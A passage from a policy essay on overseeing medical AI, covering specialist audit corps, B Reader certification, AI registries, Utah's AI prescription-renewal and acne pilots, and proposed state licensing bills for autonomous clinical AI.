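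The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the program answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 per cent of the time and the specialist 97 per cent, with unrelated errors, they disagree on 7.7 per cent of scans, and the specialist is wrong in 37 per cent of those disagreements. The corps could still detect a fall in the program's accuracy to 93 per cent if the specialists' accuracy stayed the same, but it would need about 1,680 cases.

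If the program is right 99 per cent of the time, the specialist is wrong in three quarters of the disagreements. A corps that used its own opinions to correct such a program would make it worse. The corps would have to settle disagreements with biopsies, repeat scans or the patient's later records.

A program can also miss more disease with little change in its overall accuracy. In the British mammography study, about 172 women in 10,000 had cancer. If the program's sensitivity fell from 54 to 30 per cent, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points, and an audit of 1,030 scans would probably not detect that change. The corps would have to sample about 60,000 women to include 1,030 with cancer. It could instead keep a set of old scans with proven cancers and test every new version of the program on them, but these tests would not reveal a problem caused by a new scanner.

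The middle plan also involves 2,000 audits a year. Even if no program changed, about 100 would show an apparent change by chance, and half of those changes would be improvements. So the corps would need to repeat an audit before telling hospitals to stop using a program.

### How would members stay skilled?

Audits would give members some of the practice that routine work gives radiologists now. Under the middle plan, each member would read about 7,000 scans from real patients a year. They should record their own opinion before seeing the machine's result, so that they practise diagnosis.

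Most of the scans the corps reads should be ordinary ones. *Radiologist burnout*, which is mainly about workload, points out that reading many normal scans helps radiologists recalibrate and remember what normal anatomy looks like, and that they need this experience to teach others. A corps that read only the scans that were difficult for a machine would lose that experience.

Members also need to find out when they were wrong. This is a good reason to put the corps in teaching hospitals, where members could follow patients, talk to surgeons and pathologists, and train new radiologists. A central institute would be easier to keep independent, but its staff might know little about what happened to the people whose scans they read.

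Froomkin and colleagues would like members to have advanced training in both medicine and machine learning. They expect some medical schools to resist adding more probability, statistics and algorithms to the curriculum. Teams of radiologists and statisticians might do the job just as well and would be easier to recruit.

### The black lung readers

The US already certifies a small group of specialists for a task that ordinary medicine seldom requires. For more than 50 years, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has certified "B Readers", physicians who classify chest x-rays for lung diseases caused by dust, such as black lung in coal miners. CT scans have largely replaced these x-rays for diagnosis, but the rules on screening and compensating workers still rely on the x-ray classification.

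The number of B Readers fell from 772 in 1993 to 189 in 2025, according to *Efforts to Enhance Participation* (Laney, Hall and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggests that changes in technology, training and perceptions of demand all contributed. Many B Readers said they could take on more work, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR), which represents the profession, so the fall does not prove that there is a shortage. But the programme has attracted only about 0.2 per cent of the country's radiologists, even though it lets them keep their ordinary jobs.

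Applicants must pass an exam and then renew their certificate every five years. Since February 2020, 226 US physicians have taken a new version of the exam, and 69 per cent passed at the first attempt. A health system that disbanded its experts therefore could not assume that any willing doctor could replace them.

Reference material can deteriorate too. An expert group set up in 2013 spent three and a half years assembling images and writing a new exam and study guide. According to the ACR, physicians from outside radiology later revised the guide and introduced multiple errors.

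NIOSH also asked whether nurse practitioners and physician assistants should be able to qualify. Of the 1,270 comments, 79 per cent opposed this, and the agency kept the programme limited to physicians. The ACR argued that other professions would read the x-rays less accurately and miss other diseases, but it was also defending its members' work. A diagnostic corps could settle such disputes by admitting anyone who passed its exam.

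The B Reader programme's recent history shows the risk of relying on public funding. Staff cuts at the health department in 2025 halted the programme, and the government reversed the cuts after the ACR and others went to court (Radiology Business' *Feds reinstate physician B Reader Program after HHS staffing cuts*). Curtis Tate of West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported that 51 workers returned after a federal judge ordered the black lung screening programme to resume. In 2026 the ACR still considered the B Reader programme's future uncertain because of reduced funding, and was ending its own training course.

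### Recruitment, budget and independence

A corps started now would compete for radiologists with hospitals that are already short of them. The share of American radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022, according to another article from the American College of Radiology. Subspecialists, whom the corps would need most, were 37 per cent more likely to leave than generalists.

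If machines later reduced the demand for radiologists, experienced ones would be easier to hire, but fewer students would enter the specialty. A corps of 600 whose members stayed for 20 years on average would need only 30 recruits a year, with perhaps only one or two in some subspecialties. It would have to offer recruits a secure career before they chose their training.

Froomkin and colleagues warn that few, if any, market signals would guide the corps' size and budget. A legislature could tie the budget to a published audit plan, so that anyone proposing a cut would have to name the findings or patients the corps would stop checking. Income from a dedicated charge would be safer than a yearly grant, though a legislature could still divert it. A charge on AI readings alone would give the corps a reason to be lenient, because it would earn more when hospitals used more AI. Charging for all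 scans would avoid that incentive.

The corps must also be independent of the companies it audits. A project at the US health research agency ARPA-H is a partial model. The agency is funding teams to build an AI system that cares for people with heart failure between appointments, and it has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to assess the results, so the developers do not choose who assesses their work. A permanent corps would also need the legal power to obtain scans from hospitals and new software versions from companies, and its members should not take paid work from those companies.

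### Could companies do this themselves?

Companies that sell diagnostic AI need good data, so they may pay for experts without any tax. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They list four things that a person who relies on the market must believe, from the most plausible to the least:

1. The companies will earn enough to keep a significant number of doctors on staff, even if years pass before a new kind of scanner requires new labels.
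2. They will find a way to train those doctors without having them diagnose patients, since patients and hospitals will prefer the machine.
3. People drawn to medicine will find this work fulfilling enough to choose it over treating patients.
4. Those people will be as good as the doctors who label data today and will, in time, become as experienced.

Developments since 2025 support the first belief. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to build HealthBench, a test of how well AI answers health questions. The physicians wrote a marking scheme for each of its 5,000 conversations, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). By June 2026, physicians working with the company had reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

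Mercor, another company that supplies experts to AI developers, claims to pay them about $2 million a day, according to Fortune (2026). Over a year, that is more than twice the estimated cost of the corps, although it covers experts in fields ranging from banking to football commentary.

There is little evidence for the second belief, because developers mostly hire doctors that hospitals have already trained. Mercor's *Radiology Expert is no longer accepting applications* directs applicants to a pool of physicians who write test cases from their own practice and grade AI answers. These physicians must be practicing, or have stopped recently enough to explain their reasoning. If hospitals stopped giving radiologists that experience, Mercor would have nobody suitable to hire. Companies could have their doctors read scans alongside the machine, as Froomkin and colleagues suggest, but they have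 little reason to pay for this while hospitals provide the practice free.

The third belief is also untested. The radiology listing offered $115 to $150 an hour for part-time work, roughly half of what an average American radiologist earns. Mercor's physicians are contractors who may wait months for a project, and the project can end early. This may suit a doctor who wants extra income, but a student could not choose it as a career instead of radiology. As for the fourth belief, the experts are good now because they are the same doctors who treat patients.

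Companies may need fewer experts than the 2019 argument assumed. On HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades answers using doctors' marking schemes, and it agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with one another, according to The Decoder. A few hundred doctors can therefore set the standard for a very large number of answers. By April 2026, a newer model outscored doctors who had unlimited time and web access (*OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, The Decoder). OpenAI still uses physicians to define a good answer, which may be easier than writing one.

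However, HealthBench tests conversations, and checking a new scanner would require people who can read its images. OpenAI also chooses what HealthBench measures and reports its own products' results. Company tests help improve a product, but hospitals have good reason to want someone else to check it.

### Public collections and registries

Public collections of labelled images let researchers and small companies build programs without buying data, and compare them on the same cases. But a fixed collection goes out of date because it has no images from newer scanners. And once developers have trained a program on the collection, it may score well partly because it has memorized the cases.

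Registries check AI programs on current patients. Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced in 2024, collects the programs' results from hospitals and compares them with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. Hospitals can see whether a program is getting worse and how it performs elsewhere. The ACR says the registry covers about a dozen uses, including detecting brain bleeds and blood clots in the lungs. Only four health systems were fully connected when Radiology Business published *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*.

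A registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports is a cheap way to monitor AI while radiologists still report every scan. If machines wrote the reports, the registry would have no human readings to compare with the AI's. A corps of specialists could then read a sample of scans, using the registry's existing connections to hospitals.

### A control group

Another safeguard is to treat some patients without AI and compare their results with everyone else's. Froomkin and colleagues think this is probably not viable. If the machine is better, the control group gets worse care, and nobody knows how large the group should be or how long the experiment should last.

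*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that it can be unethical *not* to have such a group. Its example is a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and the aspirin prevents some of the cases. These women's results then make their risk look lower than it was, so a score retrained on those results may miss similar women, who would then go without aspirin.

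To prevent this, doctors would treat a random group of women according to ordinary guidelines, without the score, and developers would retrain the score on data from that group alone. In a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that the best size for the group is about 10,300, or 2.6 per cent. A rough calculation from their figures implies fewer than 40 extra cases of pre-eclampsia in the group. Without the group, the updated score would be less reliable for everybody. The numbers come partly from synthetic data, but the example shows that a control group can be small.

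The argument is stronger for predicting and treating disease than for diagnosing it. Aspirin can prevent pre-eclampsia, whereas reading a scan doesn't change whether the patient already has a tumour. A specialist and a machine can read the same scan separately, and the patient can benefit from both readings. An audit by the corps would therefore provide a human comparison without withholding the machine from anyone. The audit would not break a closed loop in treatment, and researchers would still need a trial or a control group to do that.

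### Competing machines

A country could also divide its patients' data among several systems, which would learn independently and exchange their best methods from time to time. Froomkin and colleagues object that a system usually becomes more accurate with more data, so dividing the data could make care worse for everyone.

The loss may be small for common findings. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes programs trained to catch another program's mistakes on head scans. The benefit of extra data began to level off after about 10,000 scans. But if a disease appears once in 10,000 scans, a collection of 100,000 contains about ten examples, and dividing it among five separate systems would leave each with about two.

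Froomkin and colleagues prefer to give several different systems the same full database. Weather forecasters do something similar when they combine several models to predict a hurricane's path. Fang and colleagues' experiment is a useful test of the idea. They had five programs check a commercial one that looks for brain bleeds on 2,919 head scans. The commercial program was wrong on 592:

| | Commercial program right | Commercial program wrong |
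|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Competing programs can therefore expose many errors, but all five repeated nearly a quarter of them. These were mostly very small bleeds or features that looked much like them. If radiologists reviewed every scan that produced any disagreement, they would have to look at 45 per cent of the scans. Fang and colleagues also tried stricter rules for issuing a warning. When the commercial program had found no bleed, the benefit outweighed the false alarms only where 30 per cent of patients had a bleed, and not where 15 or 5 per cent did. This method might be a poor way to find missed cases in a screening service, where disease is much rarer.

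Competition may not last without legal intervention. The high cost of developing a diagnostic program favours one large supplier, and a company with exclusive access to patients' data can keep rivals out. Reviewers of a data-sharing deal between the NHS and DeepMind, Google's AI company, warned about such monopoly power. Froomkin and colleagues suggest that governments may eventually need compulsory licences, which would make companies share training data at a set price. Courts would also have to decide whether a hospital must consult more than one program, and who is liable if it follows the wrong one.

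The US government is also paying for machines that supervise other machines. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* programme aims to detect when a clinical program has got worse and correct it without human oversight. In the heart-failure project, a Stanford team is building an AI system to watch for unsafe recommendations. Such systems could check every case, which a corps could not afford. Specialists would still have to test the supervising system on cases it had passed as safe, because an error that both machines make produces no warning.

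## What if AI may diagnose and treat without a doctor?

Machines can already diagnose American patients without a clinician checking the result, but only in a few narrow tasks. Utah is now testing whether AI can renew and write prescriptions, and several bills would license AI to provide care, much as states license doctors. The best argument for licensing AI is that it can reach people who would otherwise get no care. There is still very little evidence about how patients fare when AI handles a broader range of tasks alone.

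### The eye devices

Diabetes can damage the retina. Early treatment often prevents blindness, but many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination. IDx-DR lets a clinic screen them without an eye doctor. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the program gives one of three results: the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, the patient has mild disease or none and should return in 12 months, or the photographs are too poor to judge. The program does not check for glaucoma or other eye diseases, or choose a treatment.

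The FDA's authorisation rested on a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), who tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. They compared its answers with those of a specialist reading centre that had more detailed images. The program had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent, above the pass marks of 85 and 82.5 per cent that the researchers had set in advance. No eye doctors examined the same patients in the ordinary way, so the trial does not show that the program beats them.

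If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, a program with those rates finds 87 of them and sends about 84 healthy people to a specialist. Those false alarms do little harm, because the patients were supposed to have an eye examination anyway. In most other diagnostic tasks, false alarms would do more harm.

The program's main advantage may be that patients get screened. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes in Baltimore. All the patients offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, but only 22 per cent of those referred to an eye doctor went within six months. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64 per cent saw a specialist. If adults behaved the same way, the program would detect the disease in 87 of every 100 people who have it, and about 56 of them would see a specialist. Ordinary referral would bring in 22. A machine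 can therefore do more good than a better-qualified doctor whom most patients never see, although the trial did not measure whether it saved anyone's sight.

American doctors gained a billing code for this kind of examination in 2021, and Medicare set a national payment of about $45 in 2022. But use grew slowly. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims under the code in a large insurance database up to June 2023.

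The maker of IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the program's errors if the clinic uses it as intended. The AMA has asked developers of autonomous systems to do this since 2019. The clinic can still be negligent if it screens the wrong patients or ignores a result. But a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph is not liable for the program's mistakes in reading one.

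### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state suspends some of its rules for a company for a limited time and studies the results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can do this only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In January 2026 a chatbot from the company Doctronic began handling prescription renewals. The patient proves their identity, photographs the label on the medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. The program checks a pharmacy database and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It was originally allowed to renew 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan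 or renew controlled substances.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in the autumn, goes further because the AI issues *first* prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the program assesses an adult's acne from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, then selects one of several pre-approved treatment pathways. It offers only creams and other topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. The service starts at 4.99 dollars a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

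Both pilots reduce doctors' involvement in stages. The terms for Doctronic come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards | All of them, for the next 1,000 patients | Daily, in a stage covering 500 patients |
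| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10 per cent, monthly | Weekly |

### Results so far

Doctronic was still in its first stage about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. One of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases.

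The 97 per cent figure is lenient. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would accept about 655 of these and question 65, and the second would accept about 43 of those 65. Only the questioned renewals got a second review, so that review could only raise the score. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

When the AI declined to renew a prescription for clinical reasons, doctors thought it was right 69 per cent of the time and too cautious in the other cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can tune the system to approve more. That would help patients who would otherwise be sent to a doctor needlessly, but it could also let through some renewals that a doctor should have stopped. The agreement figures would no longer apply, because they were measured before the change.

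About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in an update titled *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It rated the disagreements between the AI and its doctors as a "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

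Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its program's recommendations in real cases. Like Doctronic's figures, this measures agreement with clinicians rather than whether patients' skin improved, which matters more to patients.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's programme at once. The board had learned of it only after the launch. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped needing the medicine. Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

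The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that the AI must ask about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It adds that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the board's role is advisory, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal.

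The last point is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to letting the AI renew prescriptions alone, which is the purpose of the later stages. The state has since taken several drugs off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and set up a joint working group with the board.

Smith's example also raises the question of what information the AI can get. A patient may not realise that a symptom matters, and a pharmacy database does not record an ulcer. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's health record. But many doctors renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, so the AI should be compared with an ordinary renewal rather than a full consultation.

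The agreement leaves patients' right to sue Doctronic intact, but protects the company and some of its doctors from professional discipline. Utah will not act against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised, if that clinician had no contact with the patient. This spares doctors from blame for decisions they did not make, but it also means patients can learn little about who is responsible from the name on the prescription.

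### How staged review differs from a permanent requirement

A doctor's review is a safeguard for each patient, and in a staged scheme it is also a test of whether doctors can stop reviewing cases. The number of cases, the pass mark and the independence of the reviewers therefore matter more than they would under a permanent requirement.

The numbers in Utah are small. If reviewers find no serious error in *n* cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*:

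| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 240 |

This assumes that reviewers notice every error at the time of review, although some harms appear only months later. The stages are long enough to reveal a program that often makes serious mistakes, but too short to establish that such mistakes are rare.

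It is also unclear how thorough Doctronic's second stage will be. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases. A sample that size would add about 100 reviewed cases instead of 1,000, leaving the highest plausible error rate at about 0.9 per cent.

The eye trial had numerical pass marks before it began. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but the list includes no targets. Officials therefore have to decide afterwards whether 91 per cent agreement is good enough, by which time the company and the state have both invested in the pilot's success.

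A permanent requirement for doctors to check AI programs means regulators never have to decide when to end the checks, but they have to justify the use of doctors' time every year. If a program proves safe, the doctors who check it could instead be treating patients whom no machine can help.

### Proposals for a licence

Sandboxes are temporary, but Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues argued in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) for licensing clinical AI much as doctors are licensed. A device regulator usually assesses a product for a stated purpose. This works for a program that reads retinal photographs, but less well for a language model that can discuss almost any illness. Medical licensing already covers people whose work is broad, through tests, supervision of their early practice and discipline later.

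Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing but told Perrone that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license" without such standards. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) have also proposed a licence. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how good care by AI alone will be, so people can support a licence without settling that dispute.

There are two reasons to test an AI system more strictly than a new doctor, and to test it again after each major change. A program repeats the same mistake wherever a clinic uses it, while a doctor's blind spot harms only some of that doctor's own patients. A company can also replace its model overnight, so the version in use may not be the one that passed the examination.

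The most detailed proposal is version 2.0 of *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir. Under the bill, a state would license companies as a new type of healthcare provider. At the highest level, their AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case, though it could not prescribe controlled substances.

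*The performance test.* A new company gets a provisional licence for two years, or less if it proves itself sooner. To keep practising after that, its system must "meet or exceed the performance of a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. This test is easier to pass than Froomkin and colleagues' test of superiority, since a machine that only matches a competent doctor qualifies. The benchmarks may include real outcomes and results for different groups of patients, but the bill does not require either.

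The state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence if it swears that it meets the requirements. That licence lasts for 90 days or until the state decides. If the state is short of staff, a company could therefore treat patients for three months before the state has decided on its application.

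*Liability.* The company owes patients the same kind of duty as a doctor does and must carry malpractice insurance. During the provisional period, a state would cap damages for pain and suffering unless the company was grossly negligent, but it would not cap compensation for financial losses. The company's medical director, a physician, is not automatically liable for what the AI does.

The bill's example of suitable insurance is 1 million dollars per incident and 3 million in total, which may be enough for one specialist. But if a program treated a million people and seriously injured one in 50,000, at 500,000 dollars each, the claims would total 10 million dollars. Under the bill, cover should reflect the number of patients, so a regulator could demand more.

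A new rule that significantly limits what licensed AI may do needs the support of two thirds of a nine-member board appointed by the governor, so any four members could block it. Four seats go to licensed health professionals, four to experts in fields such as technology, ethics and patient safety, and one to a member of the public. The regulator must also show that the rule is the least restrictive way to deal with the risk.

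*Records.* Companies must keep a copy of each version of their system for two years, which would help an injured patient prove what went wrong. But the duty does not cover parts that the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model, which would do most of the diagnosing in many of these services.

Version 2.1 followed on 25 September and keeps the main terms described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, has posted a very similar draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It becomes the council's official policy only if the board approves it.

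US Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. It would let AI count as a prescriber under federal drug law if both a state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the program. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, so none would have qualified then.

Unlike the FDA, the Cicero bill classes much clinical AI as a professional service, which states regulate, so a company could get one kind of licence without FDA clearance. But a state cannot waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the questions of whether its program is a medical device and whether it needed the FDA's permission. A court could rule that such a program is a device that needs permission, and halt the service even though a state had licensed it.

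### The case for letting AI work alone

Supporters point to the shortage of clinicians. In 24 of Utah's 29 counties, at least part of the county has too few primary care doctors, according to Doctronic's application. Requiring a doctor for every decision cannot help patients there if no doctor is available. The Cicero Institute adds that people will use AI for their health whatever the law says. In its summary of the bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, it argues that a licensed and insured service is safer than a consumer app that is neither.

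This is a strong argument, since millions of Americans already skip visits after consulting an unlicensed chatbot. The eye trial in Baltimore also supports it. But its strength depends on what care patients would otherwise get. It justifies autonomous AI for someone who would wait months for an appointment, but gives little reason to replace doctors at a city hospital that has plenty of them.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. Multiplying the two gives 37,500 deaths, but renewals could prevent only some of them, because the 30 per cent includes people who cannot afford the drug. The pilot could test Pavelle's claim by comparing how regularly its users and similar patients outside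 it take their medicine.

Supporters can also argue that needless review does harm. If a machine is accurate enough, doctors who check its answers may introduce more errors than they correct. Review also takes doctors' time. At three minutes each, reviewing 100,000 renewals takes 5,000 hours, enough for 15,000 appointments of 20 minutes.

### The case against

There is little evidence on outcomes. The eye devices were tested in a proper trial before the FDA authorised them, but they do one narrow task. Doctronic's figures compare its AI with its own doctors, and come from a period when those doctors approved every prescription. Bressman told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The main evidence at that point was a company paper on diagnosing new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether to renew an old drug. In that paper, the AI's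 leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of 500 telehealth consultations.

Accountability is weaker too. Azra Bihorac, the physician who writes the site Nonalgorithmic, points out that a licensing board can question a doctor about a decision and discipline them personally. A state can fine a company or take away its licence, but software made the decision. Bihorac contrasts the model bill with the AMA's October framework, which would authorise an AI system for a defined function without making it a provider. This narrower approach makes it easier to specify what the evidence must prove. It would work well for acne creams and retinal photographs, but a system that treats any condition a patient brings would need a great many authorisations.

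Both sides have money at stake. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears, and under the bill, regulation must not protect existing professions. But the bill's damages cap and two-thirds rule protect AI companies, as Bihorac notes. The bill also forbids insurers to refuse coverage for a medically necessary service just because a licensed AI provided it, if they would have covered it from a human. Independent data on how patients fare would be more useful to legislators than either side's account of the other's motives.

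### What would a licence need to protect expertise?

None of this addresses the long-run worry that a specialty will lose its experts. The worry is small for acne and routine renewals, because family doctors will go on treating patients with the same conditions. But licensing AI to report scans or read pathology slides without a doctor could take away most of the work that keeps specialists skilled.

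The Cicero bill would do little about this. It sets companies' fees to cover the cost of running the scheme, which leaves nothing for training specialists or labelling data. It requires a plan for a company's failure, including the transfer of patients' records within 72 hours, but doesn't cover who would then diagnose those patients.

Suppose a licensed program reports a million scans a year and the state suspends it after finding a fault. If each radiologist reports 13,900 scans a year, hospitals would need about 72 radiologists to take over. Auditing 5 per cent of the program's scans would have kept fewer than four in full-time practice. An audit can therefore reveal the fault but not supply enough radiologists to replace the program. The state would need to pay for a reserve of radiologists, or approve a second program in advance and check that it does not share the first one's weaknesses.

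A licence for such a program could include four conditions:

- The company pays a charge on each case, which funds independent specialists and training places.
- Those specialists read a random sample and record their own opinion before seeing the machine's.
- The licence covers named scanners and groups of patients, and the company must test the program again on new expert labels or biopsy results before using it on others.
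- Every record shows whether a machine or a person wrote it.

The charge would be the hardest to defend in a legislature, because today's patients would pay it and most of the benefit would go to future patients. But it could be small, because by the earlier estimate a corps of specialists would cost less than a fifth as much as having a radiologist review every scan.
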